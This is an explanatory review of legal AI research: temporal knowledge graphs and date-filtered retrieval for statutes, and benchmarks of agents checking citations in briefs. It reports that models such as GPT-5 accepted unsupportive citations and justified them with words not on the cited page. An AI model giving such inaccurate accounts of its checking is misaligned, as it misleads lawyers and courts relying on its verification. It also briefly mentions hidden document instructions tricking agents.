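| Item | A law or part of a law, with a permanent identifier | The *caput* of Article 6 |
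| Version | The state of an item during a certain period | The *caput* from the 2000 amendment until the 2010 amendment |
| Text unit | The wording, in one language | The Portuguese sentence that lists the social rights |
| Action | An official act that starts or ends versions | The change to the *caput* made by Amendment 26/2000 |

Each version records which action produced it and, if it is no longer in force, which action ended it. An agent can therefore go from a sentence to the act that introduced it without searching. A new law only produces versions, a repeal only ends them, and an ordinary amendment does both. Other objects represent subjects, types of provision, and relations such as citations.

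When an amendment changes one sentence, the graph gets new versions of that sentence and of the parts that contain it. Neighboring provisions keep their existing versions. This saves space because the graph does not store a full copy of the Constitution after every amendment. It can also improve search, since identical copies of an unchanged provision would otherwise fill the results.

Building the graph starts with dividing each law into its parts. De Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, suggests using either a language model or the parser from LexML, a Brazilian project that converts legislation into structured files, and recommends human review in both cases. Probability Isolation applies when the agent handles a question, not when the graph is built, so a language model's mistake during construction could enter the graph and later look like an established fact.

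### Valid time and transaction time

The graph distinguishes valid time, when a rule was in force, from transaction time, when the system recorded it. An agent sets them with the parameters "at" and "observerTime".

Suppose a law sets a fee of 50 reais from March 1, but the official gazette misprints it as 500. On April 10, the gazette publishes a correction that applies from March 1.

| Date in question (at) | Viewed from (observerTime) | Fee returned |
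|---|---|---|
| March 15 | March 20 | 500 reais |
| March 15 | May 1 | 50 reais |

Someone checking what they owed on March 15 needs the corrected figure, but a reviewer judging advice a lawyer gave on March 20 needs the uncorrected one, because nobody could have known about the correction then.

Transaction time also helps a reviewer repeat an old retrieval after the database has changed. The parameter defaults to the current time, so the log must record the actual date and time used, even when the agent omits the parameter. In the paper's definitions, the call that finds the version for a given date accepts a transaction time, but the calls that list all versions of an item and return their wording do not. Unless an implementation adds the parameter to those calls, a reviewer cannot be sure of reproducing their results.

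A law can also be formally valid before it has practical effect, since legislatures often give people time to prepare. The API has a separate operation, getApplicableVersions, for the date from which a rule applies. An agent that checks only validity could cite a rule that did not yet bind anyone.

### Article 6 on May 20, 2001

De Martim's simplest example asks for the text of the *caput* of Article 6 on May 20, 2001. The agent makes three calls.

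| Call | Type | What it leaves in the log |
|---|---|---|
| resolveItemReference, with "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution" | Probabilistic | The phrase, and a ranked list of provisions with confidence scores |
| getValidVersions, with the chosen identifier and 2001-05-20 | Deterministic | The identifier, the date, and the version with its start and end dates |
| getVersionTextUnits, with the version's identifier, Brazilian Portuguese and "canonical" | Deterministic | The official wording |

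The model then writes the answer, which is another probabilistic step. On that day the *caput* listed education, health, work, housing, leisure, security, social security, the protection of mothers and children, and assistance to the destitute. Housing had been added the previous year, while food and transportation were not yet on the list.

The word "canonical" in the last call matters because the graph can also store summaries and alternative names as text units. An agent that requested a summary could mistake it for the wording of the law.

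The Constitution's transitional provisions have their own Article 6, so a user who asks only for "Article 6" could mean that one or the one in the main text. The first call returns the candidates, and the agent must choose one or ask the user. If the agent chooses wrongly, the other two calls will still succeed but return the wrong article. The first call also accepts a date, which an agent should supply when a legislature may have renumbered the law.

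### How Amendment 26 added the right to housing

A harder question is how the wording of the *caput* changed when an amendment added the right to housing. The user does not name the amendment, so the agent has to find it.

| Step | Call | Type | What it leaves in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the *caput* | resolveItemReference | Probabilistic | The candidates and their scores |
| 2. List its versions | getItemVersions | Deterministic | The identifier and dates of every version |
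| 3. Get the wording of each | getVersionTextUnits, once per version | Deterministic | All the texts in order |
| 4. Find the act behind the change | getActionById, using the action recorded in the first version that contains "moradia" (housing) | Deterministic | The type and date of the change, and the versions it ended and produced |
| 5. Compare the texts before and after | An ordinary text comparison outside the API | Deterministic | The exact words that changed |
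| 6. Find the law that ordered the change | getVersionById, then getItemAncestors | Deterministic | The clause that ordered the change and the law it belongs to, Amendment 26/2000 |

The comparison shows a single insertion. The words "a moradia" appear between "o trabalho" (work) and "o lazer" (leisure), and nothing else is different.

Before step 4, the agent has to work out which version first mentions housing. De Martim describes this as something the agent observes. If the language model does this by reading the texts, the supposedly deterministic part includes a probabilistic step. A plain search for the word "moradia" would be safer, though the model would still have to choose the word. But the log contains every version, so a reviewer can quickly check whether the agent picked the right one.

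An ordinary search for "moradia" could also find Article 6, but it would not identify the act that inserted the word.

The same links work in the other direction. The operation getActionsBySource returns every provision that Amendment 26 changed, added or repealed. Searching for the amendment's number could miss some of them, because the amended text need not mention it.

### Why the agent cannot write its own database queries

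Many systems let a language model write queries in a database language such as SQL. This is more flexible than a fixed list of operations, but de Martim rejects it, mainly because a faulty query can run without an error message. For example, if a model requests the text of Article 6 but omits the date condition, the query is still valid and may return the 1988 wording, and neither the agent nor the user has reason to suspect a problem.

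With getValidVersions, programmers write the rules about dates once and test them, and every agent uses the same code. Programmers can also redesign the database without retraining or re-instructing the agents. Giving agents only read operations also reduces the harm they can do if hidden instructions in a document trick a model into misusing its tools.

Because of this restriction, a question that the designers did not anticipate may take many calls, or the agent may have to report that it cannot answer. De Martim prefers an explicit failure to a plausible wrong answer when the stakes are high, but accepts that ordinary search may suit exploratory research better.

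The fixed operations still do not fully solve the missing-date problem. The date in getValidVersions is optional and defaults to the present, so an agent that omits it gets today's text without a warning. The omission is easier to spot in a log than in a long SQL query, but someone still has to check the log. De Martim suggests, as future work, that software could reject plans that lack a necessary date, but making the date compulsory would be simpler.

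### What the guarantee depends on

A deterministic call is only as reliable as the graph it queries. If nobody had entered Amendment 26, the call for May 20, 2001 would return the 1988 text without the right to housing, and the log would show no error. De Martim acknowledges that the design shifts part of the reliability problem from retrieval to building and maintaining the graph.

That work is expensive because legal experts have to map each law onto the data model, check the result, and update it as new amendments and corrections arrive. In Brazil, the compiled texts they might start from, which apply all later amendments to a law, are unofficial and not authoritative.

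Court rulings are a larger gap, because the specification concentrates on legislation and leaves court decisions to later work. The data model can represent them, and getValidVersions returns a list partly because a court's interpretation can be in force alongside the text. An agent using a graph of legislation alone would get the same text on the presumption of innocence for 2017 and 2020, although the Supreme Court reversed the rule in between.

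The agent can also choose the wrong law. It might retrieve a constitutional article when an ordinary statute governs the question, or ask for the law on the date of a trial when the law on the date of the events applies. In both cases, the calls would succeed. De Martim makes a similar point about combining operations. To find out which rule applied to a past situation, an agent may have to retrieve the version in force, check for binding rulings, and check whether anything had replaced either. The answer can look complete even if the agent skips a step.

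### The case for better search

An opponent of SAT-Graph can accept all three faults and still argue that a graph is unnecessary. A modern agent can notice that a provision has changed, look for the amendment, search again and compare dates. If every text in the collection has a start date and an end date, a simple filter can remove the versions that were not in force on a given date. If the user wants to know why a provision changed, the agent can read the amending law. This approach needs dated texts but no elaborate data model, so it can cover more law for the same money, and it improves as language models improve.

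*How Agentic Search Unlocks Legal Research Intelligence* describes a commercial system of this kind from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The agent plans the research, chooses sources, retrieves material and checks for gaps, then searches again if necessary. Early versions made only one or two searches whatever the question, and often missed relevant sources. After Harvey's lawyers wrote test questions and its engineers adjusted the instructions, the agent made between 3 and 10 retrievals for complex questions, and its precision in choosing tools rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The article does not report how often the answers were right or mention filtering by date.

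The best evidence for date filters comes from French tax law. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of tax provisions from France's official legal database, which gives the start and end dates of each version. Dates matter because the same article can give different figures over time. Under Article 219, the standard corporate tax rate fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% by 2022. The researchers asked eleven models 209 questions about less well-known tax figures, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained both the right article and the right figure.

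| What the model had | Correct answers, average of eleven models |
|---|---|
| Its memory only | 3.0% |
| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| Search, then the version in force on the date | 98.3% |
| The right article in the right version | 99.1% |

The first two figures are low partly because the researchers dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in a trial run, and the current text contained the answer to only one of the remaining questions. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary systems get dates wrong, but it does show that dated texts can solve the problem without a graph and that using a better model doesn't make up for lacking them. The weakest model scored 95% with the dated texts, while the best scored 12% from memory.

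The questions were also easy to search for, since about 84% contained the article number. Each asked for one figure on one date, so the test did not cover questions about the wording before a particular amendment or the difference between two versions. The housing example is one such question.

The French system has more in common with de Martim's design than the dispute suggests. Cymbler and colleagues did not use a graph, but they also separated search from exact retrieval. The search component only has to find the right article, and its index contains just three versions of each. A separate program then uses the article's permanent identifier and the date to look up the version in force.

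### Harder questions about old law

The French questions asked for a figure on a stated date. Users more often describe events and leave the system to work out that an older law applies. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this with German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one question, set on March 3, 2017, a police officer suspects a driver of being drunk and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful because the exception that now allows it did not come into force until August 2017.

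A language model wrote 697 questions and answers, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with an expert's on a sample. The table shows results for 113 questions in which one older provision decided the case. Each cell gives the share of answers that got full marks for the conclusion, then the share that got full marks for using the right version.

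| Model | Memory only | Web search | Retrieval with a date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 35% | 47% / 45% | 73% / 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 15% | 64% / 63% | 79% / 73% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% / 12% | 40% / 15% | 50% / 48% |

The date filter helped every model and worked better than the models' web search. With web search, answers about events before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers about later events. Search engines probably favor recent pages, which tend to contain current law.

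Even with the date filter, a quarter to a half of the answers did not get full marks for the version. The filter removed texts that were not in force on the date, so many of these failures probably had other causes. The model had to identify the right statute before the search began, and the search then returned only the six closest passages. ChatGPT-5.2 also declined to answer 11 of the 113 questions. When a question depended on several provisions that had changed at different times, the share of answers with full marks for the version fell to between 30% and 52%.

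A graph might help with some of these failures by leading the agent from one provision to another that it refers to, but it would not help the agent choose which statute to start from. Better models might make that choice correctly. Claude's web search was only about 11 percentage points behind its date-filtered retrieval in getting the right version, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The results therefore give some support to the view that better search will be enough.

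A date filter also needs a date, and Prior and colleagues used a program to search the question for one. This works when the user states the date, but if they write "last spring" or describe a contract that ran for ten years, the agent has to work out which date applies. SAT-Graph has the same weakness, since its calls use whatever date the agent supplies.

### Teaching an agent to use dates

An agent can learn to include dates in its searches more often. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Chinese legal questions, rewarding it for correct final answers. The model could search the web and a collection of 16 statutes in all their historical versions, where a filter removed versions not in force at the relevant time. On the main test questions, it included a date in 502 searches, compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents built on the same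 base model.

One example is a dispute about a will from the early 2000s. The agent learned through repeated web search that the rule on notarized wills had changed in 2021, so it used exact retrieval to get the older Inheritance Law from the statute collection. Under that law, a recorded will could not override a notarized one. The other systems applied the current Civil Code and reached the opposite conclusion.

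The trained agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text when reproducing a provision as it stood in a given year, compared with 54.0 for the best of the other search agents. The other agent had only web search, so the gap reflects the dated collection as well as the training. Having the right text did not always lead to better legal conclusions. On multiple-choice questions about legal cases, the trained agent got 46% right, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model with no search tools, got 50%.

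### What a graph might add

In *J-KGRAG*, Oliveira, Lima and colleagues compared a graph directly with ordinary RAG. They used 42 documents from the audit court of the Brazilian state of Goiás. Ten were from 2023, and later documents had amended, revoked or corrected all ten. A language model extracted a graph that recorded which articles each document contained and which articles amended or revoked others. After an ordinary search, the system followed these links one step to find changes the search had missed.

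In one example, the court had replaced the supervisor of an audit team. Ordinary RAG returned the wrong name, while the graph led to the later order with the right one. On 53 questions, the factual correctness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.137 with ordinary RAG to 0.202 with the graph added. It reached 0.240 when the model received the information from the graph without the original passages.

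These scores are all low, and the test was small. The same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the graph, wrote the answers and graded them. The graph was also much simpler than SAT-Graph and had no periods of validity. Oliveira and colleagues show that links between amendments can help a search that ignores dates, but not that a graph is better than a date filter.

None of these experiments tests SAT-Graph or compares a graph with a date filter on the same material. A fair test would give both systems the same dated texts and language model. It would include some questions that need only the text on a given day, and others about what a particular amendment changed or which act introduced a phrase. De Martim proposes a benchmark along these lines, perhaps based on the Brazilian Constitution, that would also check whether the agent chose the right intermediate steps.

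Until someone runs such a test, the case for a full graph is strongest where users need to trace amendments. A developer who has texts with reliable dates can answer the question about May 20, 2001 without a graph. Finding the source of the right to housing also requires a record of which act produced each version, but a simple table could hold that. In some countries, the bigger obstacle is getting the dated texts. Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues had to rely on a privately run website.

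## LePhantomCite: agents checking the citations in a brief

A legal research agent can check its citations while it writes, but courts and opposing lawyers receive a finished brief and have to find out which of its citations are wrong. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues, who ran the Princeton drafting experiment, published LePhantomCite (short for "Legal Phantom Citation"), a benchmark that tests whether agents can do this. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. The best agents found almost every citation to a nonexistent case, but they were much worse at finding wrong page numbers and often flagged correct citations.

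### Five kinds of faulty citation

The researchers took 1,000 of the texts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They inserted faults into half of these excerpts, using five types of error that courts have found in real filings.

| Fault | Number | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
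| Case name mismatch | 189 | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Incorrect pincite | 177 | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Verbatim misquote | 167 | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | Appeals courts review a certain ruling afresh | Appeals courts defer to the trial court on that ruling |

A program created non-existent citations by combining a made-up reporter with random volume and page numbers. It created name mismatches by swapping in the name or number of another real case, and wrong pincites by substituting an earlier page of the same decision. It changed a case's name or number everywhere in a brief, so that an agent could not find the fault by comparing two mentions of the case. A language model, Qwen3-32B, replaced words in quotations with synonyms and rewrote statements of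 law so that the cited case no longer supported them.

The other 300 texts come from the earlier chatbot study by Dahl and colleagues, in which language models stated the main holdings of real cases. The Princeton researchers checked each statement using Westlaw and found 42 without an error. The remaining 258 are genuine AI mistakes and make up more than half of the content misrepresentations.

The non-existent citations are easier to spot than the invented *Varghese* citation in *Mata*, which named a real reporter. A program could reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th" just by checking a list of reporters.

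### What the agents could do

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) had already included citation checking in *LegalCiteBench*, but their models had to work from memory. In the Princeton test, an agent could choose among eight actions:

- look up a citation in CourtListener
- search CourtListener by keyword
- search the web
- fetch an opinion by its ID
- search for words in a fetched opinion
- read part of a fetched opinion
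- take notes
- think

These tools keep search and fetch separate. The researchers told the agent to try the exact lookup first and to search only if that failed.

After each action, the agent updated a written list of the citations, quotations and legal claims in the text, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then chose the action it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The method is named after Bayesian optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing experiments, but here the model simply judges how informative each action would be.

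The agent could take at most 30 actions per text. No text has more than 17 case citations, and the median text has two, but one citation can require a lookup, a fetch and several searches for the quoted words.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. It planned its own work and had web tools and a connection to CourtListener. It was limited to 30 turns but could make several tool calls in each.

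The agent's final answer was a list of passages it judged faulty. A listed passage counted as a match if it contained a marked fault or was part of one. Recall is again the share of marked faults that were found, and precision is the share of listed passages that matched. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The researchers calculated the scores on 390 texts set aside for testing.

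### What the agents found

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 82.8% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.8% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.5% | 57.7% | 34.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2% | 65.3% | 30.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1% | 47.1% | 22.9% | 35.5% |

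GPT-5 found the most faults, but more than half of the passages it flagged were fine. About three-quarters of Claude Code's flags were correct, but it missed 37% of the faults. Claude Code had the best F1 score, although its margin of error slightly overlaps with GPT-5's. A lawyer checking one important brief might accept GPT-5's false alarms to miss fewer faults, while a court clerk screening hundreds of filings might not have time for them.

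Liu and colleagues also report a second set of results, in which GPT-5 reached 84.4% recall and an F1 score of 55.0%, and the tools raised its recall by 26.2 percentage points. These figures imply 40.8% precision, and 58.2% recall without tools. In both sets, the tools helped GPT-5 find many more faults, but most of its flags were wrong.

All the models found more faults when given tools, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised more false alarms. Its precision fell from 27.8% to 20.2% and its F1 score from 34.5% to 30.9%.

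OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is from the same year. Claude Opus 4.8 is from 2026, but Anthropic has since replaced it too. The November 2026 results in *NitiBench+* cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Terra and several versions of Gemini 4. No LePhantomCite results for these newer models have turned up, and they may well do better.

### Why existence is easier to check than support

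The table shows recall for each type of fault.

| Fault | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| Case name mismatch | 97.1% | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Content misrepresentation | 84.0% | 66.4% | 55.7% |
| Verbatim misquote | 82.6% | 71.7% | 67.4% |
| Incorrect pincite | 18.2% | 3.6% | 16.4% |

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, points out that a database lookup is enough to find a non-existent citation or a name mismatch, but finding the other faults requires the text of the opinion. GPT-5's perfect score for non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks, because all of these citations used made-up case reporters and the percentages suggest that the test set contained only about 31 of them.

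GPT-5's scores average about 78% when weighted by how common each fault is in the dataset, below its overall recall of 82.8%. The scoring rule may explain the difference, because it counts two flagged passages that overlap the same fault as two matches.

GPT-5 probably did well on quotations and legal claims because it read more. It spent 46.6% of its actions searching inside opinions it had already fetched. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, spent 16.4% of its actions that way and about half looking up citations.

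A character-by-character comparison should do better than any of these agents on misquotes, as long as the opinion's text is available. It would only have to allow for the ellipses and square brackets that lawyers use to mark their changes to a quotation.

Pincites are harder partly because free databases often lack the page breaks of the printed reporters. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score to this gap, not to the model's ability. One brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608–09 of volume 130 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the decision begins on page 599. It then tried page 599 and found both phrases in the opinion, but the opinion's text had no page numbers. At step 28 it found a court committee's document online that put one phrase on page 605 and the other on page 608. GPT-5 did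 not flag the citation, and the page number was still pending when it finished.

In the other set of GPT-5 results, recall was 52.8% for pincites, 95.2% for misquotes and 83.2% for misrepresentations. In describing the fetch tool, the researchers mention markers that show where each printed page begins, if the opinion has them. These markers probably explain the improvement on pincites.

But page numbers alone would not solve the problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them the text of the cited page so they did not have to find it. When Verma replaced a citation with one to an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

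In one example, a court wrote that judges must analyze statements in context, and cited page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, and claimed that the page "explicitly says" that courts must consider an alleged misrepresentation in its context.

Verma concludes that the models accept a page on the right topic without checking that it supports the claim. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 justified its answer with words that were not on the page. A reader who trusted the explanation would have been more confident in a bad citation. When GPT-5 missed an error and the citing text contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a simple text comparison would have caught most of those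 errors.

Telling the models to check the cited page more strictly helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also made them flag more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-4.1's recall for wrong pages rose from 38% to 66%, while its false alarms on valid citations rose from 11% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.6 handled this trade-off better, with recall rising from 37% to 52% and false alarms only from 4% to 5%. The models' true recall could be somewhat higher, because some of the changed pages may have supported the claim. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on only 84% to 88% of a sample.

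### When the database has no match

About a tenth of the citations in the Princeton briefs had no match in CourtListener. Many of these use numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assigns to decisions in its own database, such as "2006 WL 644442". The researchers did not alter any of the unmatched citations, so an agent that flagged one raised a false alarm. The test set contained about 130 of them.

| System | Valid but unmatched citations flagged as faulty |
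|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen 27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

If 10 of a brief's 100 citations are missing from the database, then at these rates Gemini would make six or seven false accusations from those 10 alone, GPT-5 two or three, and Claude Code about one.

When a lookup failed, the stronger agents searched other sources before deciding whether to flag the citation. For example, 2006 WL 644442 is *Walters v. Benedict College*, a decision by a federal trial court in South Carolina. GPT-5's lookup failed, but a web search found a document from another federal court that cited *Walters* under the same number, and the agent accepted the citation. Of 129 unmatched citations, GPT-5 did not flag 98. It confirmed 41 of them through other sources, left 40 pending after an inconclusive search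 and never checked the remaining 17.

Claude Code tended to search for the decision by its content. This often works, because CourtListener may hold a decision without its Westlaw number. But a match confirms only that the case exists, so an invented Westlaw number attached to a real case would pass the check.

Web searches can also mislead an agent. Finding a citation in someone else's brief proves little, because that brief may contain fabricated citations too. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested whether models could classify 6,294 legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled. The models did worse with unrestricted web search than from memory, because the search returned unreliable material without legal authority.

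The Princeton agents kept track of unresolved citations while they worked, but their final answers listed only the passages they considered faulty. A reader could not tell whether the agent had confirmed a citation, failed to find it or run out of time. Three verdicts would be more useful:

| Verdict | Evidence | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The name and number match, and the text supports the claim | Check that the case is still good law |
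| Contradicted | The number belongs to another case, or the complete text lacks the quoted words | Correct or remove the citation |
| Not found | The database has no match, no full text or no page numbers | Try another database, or ask the writer for a copy |

*NitiBench+* handles missing data similarly. If its collection of Thai law is too incomplete to show whether a cited section exists, for instance because it lacks the text of a repealed law, *NitiBench+* counts the citation as neither real nor invented.

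The test makes a failed lookup seem less suspicious than it is. All the invented citations had fake reporters, and the researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could find, so an unmatched citation with a real reporter was almost always genuine. In a real filing, such a citation could easily be invented. A reader should therefore follow up every "not found" result without assuming that the lawyer made the case up.

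### The cost of checking after drafting

GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 actions per text and reached the 30-action limit in 36.7% of texts. The researchers examined the non-existent cases, name mismatches and misquotes it missed, and attributed a quarter of these misses to the limit.

Many of the actions achieved nothing. GPT-5 repeated a lookup or search in 52.3% of the texts, often because the first attempt had found nothing. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched for it again in slightly different words, and treated the citation as doubtful when the new search failed. In another 21.4% of the misses, it gave its answer in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked a quotation or claim.

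Claude Code repeated itself less, and only 7.4% of its calls were exact duplicates. But 21.5% of its CourtListener calls were invalid because it guessed how to call the tools from its training data instead of first checking which ones were available.

Better software around the model could prevent much of this waste. It could save the result of each lookup and block identical requests. It could also send the whole brief to CourtListener's lookup service and check for non-existent cases and wrong names before the agent started. The agent could then use its actions for reading.

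The texts contain about 3.5 citations each, so GPT-5 needed roughly five actions per citation, and about two of those were requests to CourtListener. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take around 200 requests, more than a free CourtListener account allows in a day. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations.

Checking a finished brief also involves working out which claim each citation is meant to support. An agent that saves the supporting passage when it writes the claim already has that information, but models find it difficult to reconstruct afterward. When Verma asked models to alter only the claim attached to one citation, they often changed text that belonged to other citations.

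### A brief with 100 citations

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty, far more than in most briefs, so an agent's flags look more reliable there than they would in practice. The share of an agent's flags that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of citations that are faulty, *r* is the agent's recall and *f* is the share of valid citations it flags.

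Suppose that 5 of a brief's 100 citations are faulty, which is close to GPT-5.1's fabrication rate in the drafting experiment, and that the agent finds 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the valid citations. The 10% is assumed, but it is reasonable because Verma measured rates between 4% and 52%, depending on the model and the type of document. The agent would then raise about 4 correct flags (5 × 0.84) and 9 or 10 wrong ones (95 × 0.10).

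| Faulty citations out of 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 7.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 8% |

The agent is equally good in all three rows. With five faulty citations, a reviewer would save a lot of time by checking 13 or 14 flags instead of 100 citations, and would miss about one fault on average. But a court that treated every flag as proof of fabrication would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right.

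False alarms will matter more as models invent fewer sources. According to *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.2 invented only one of the 4,940 sections of Thai law it cited from memory. If invented citations became that rare in briefs, nearly every source flagged as non-existent would be real, unless false alarms became just as rare.

Real briefs would also be harder to check because they are much longer than the test excerpts, which gives an agent more chances to lose track or run out of actions. A real citation can have several faults, but the researchers inserted only one at a time. The excerpts come from professional appeals briefs, not from filings by people without lawyers, who account for many of the known AI errors. The agents also checked only case citations and did not check whether the cases were still good law.

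The researchers corrected their answer key after GPT-5 found mistakes that the original lawyers had made. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another misspelled *Plyler v. Doe*. The correction probably raised GPT-5's score slightly, because the researchers reviewed only GPT-5's false alarms. Finding these mistakes also suggests that such agents could be useful to lawyers before they file a brief, when checking a false alarm takes a few minutes and the lawyer should already have the cited cases at hand.

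## LexAgentHallu: agents with exact lookup working on Chinese law

An agent that answers a legal question can make more kinds of errors than one that checks a finished brief. It can misread the facts or misuse its tools, as well as cite the wrong source. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agent configurations for all of these errors. Of these configurations, 15 could both search Chinese legislation and look up an article by its number.

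A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released the LexAgentHallu benchmark in September 2026. It has 3,414 questions, from multiple-choice exam questions to requests for legal advice. Even the best configuration made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, where a run is one attempt at one question. Errors count anywhere in a run, including in reasoning that a user would never see.

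### The 27 kinds of error

The benchmark defines 19 types of errors of law and 8 types of errors of process, which concern how the agent works. Mistakes about court procedure count as errors of law. The last column gives a rough estimate of whether a lookup could catch each type, based on the definitions by Zhou and colleagues, who did not sort the errors this way themselves.

| Group | Kinds | Example | Would the article's text expose it? |
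|---|---|---|---|
| Law: sources | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles | Usually |
| Law: rules and concepts | 6 | Calling a contract voidable when it is void | Sometimes |
| Law: court procedure | 5 | Giving the general time limit for civil claims as two years instead of three | Sometimes |
| Law: applying rules to facts | 4 | Stating that a couple divorced by agreement when the question does not mention it | No |
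| Process: planning and reasoning | 5 | Choosing a criminal charge before reading all the facts | No |
| Process: memory | 1 | Answering a different question from the one the user asked | No |
| Process: tools | 2 | Looking up the wrong article number | Rarely |

The sources group includes both fabricated and misgrounded citations. One example is the claim that Article 1062 of the Civil Code governs a married couple's joint debts, when it governs their joint property. An agent that fetched and read the article would probably notice the mistake. The same kind of error also includes citing an article that the agent describes accurately but that does not apply to the case, which the agent may not be able to detect from the article's text alone.

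### Tools for search and lookup

Three of the frameworks (programs that organize a model's work into steps) share a set of 14 tools. The two most important for citations are these:

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| law_retrieval | A description in ordinary language | The full text of the articles closest in meaning |
| law_check | A reference such as "Article 201 of the Criminal Law" | The full text of that article |

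Other tools find similar court cases, related criminal charges and document templates. A web search covers material missing from the local collection, such as new policies and local regulations. Five more tools help the agent check its work. One of them, fact_law_relevance_check, checks whether an article applies to the facts. In the system that introduced this tool, a language model makes that judgment, so the check can be wrong in the same way as the agent.

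Because law_retrieval returns whole articles instead of snippets, an agent can read and quote the law accurately without calling law_check. law_check is most useful when the agent already has an article number, perhaps from memory, and needs to read the article. It doesn't accept a date, so it cannot return an earlier version of the article.

The instructions for two of the frameworks, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, tell the agent to use law_check whenever it knows the exact article number. But the agent can ignore this, because no program rejects a citation that lacks a matching lookup. Other instructions discourage checking by telling the agent to answer immediately if general knowledge or basic legal principles are enough, and to stop calling tools once it has clear reasons for every option in a multiple-choice question. These rules do little to make a model check an article it is confidently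 wrong about.

### How LawThinker checks its work

ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, for up to eight steps. Plan-and-Execute writes a plan and then carries it out, in up to ten steps. Both can use all 14 tools throughout, and neither has a separate verification stage.

LawThinker does. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, designed it at Renmin University of China to catch errors before the agent builds on them:

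1. The agent reasons about the question and calls a search tool when it needs information.
2. Software outside the model intercepts the result and starts a verifier, which is the same language model with separate instructions.
3. The verifier chooses from six checking tools, including law_check, to test whether the information is accurate, relevant to the facts and consistent with legal procedure.
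4. The agent receives the assessment and decides whether to continue, revise its reasoning or search again.

The software forces the agent to verify, but the verifier chooses the tools and may not call law_check.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who has paid child support, then discovers that he is not the father, and ask whether he can reclaim the money. A model working without tools correctly answers that he can, but cites Article 985 of the Civil Code instead of Article 122. Both articles concern unjust enrichment, meaning a gain with no legal basis, so the model seems to have matched the topic but picked the wrong provision. An exact lookup would have confirmed that Article 985 exists and deals with unjust enrichment, but the verifier would still have had to recognize that Article 122 was the proper basis.

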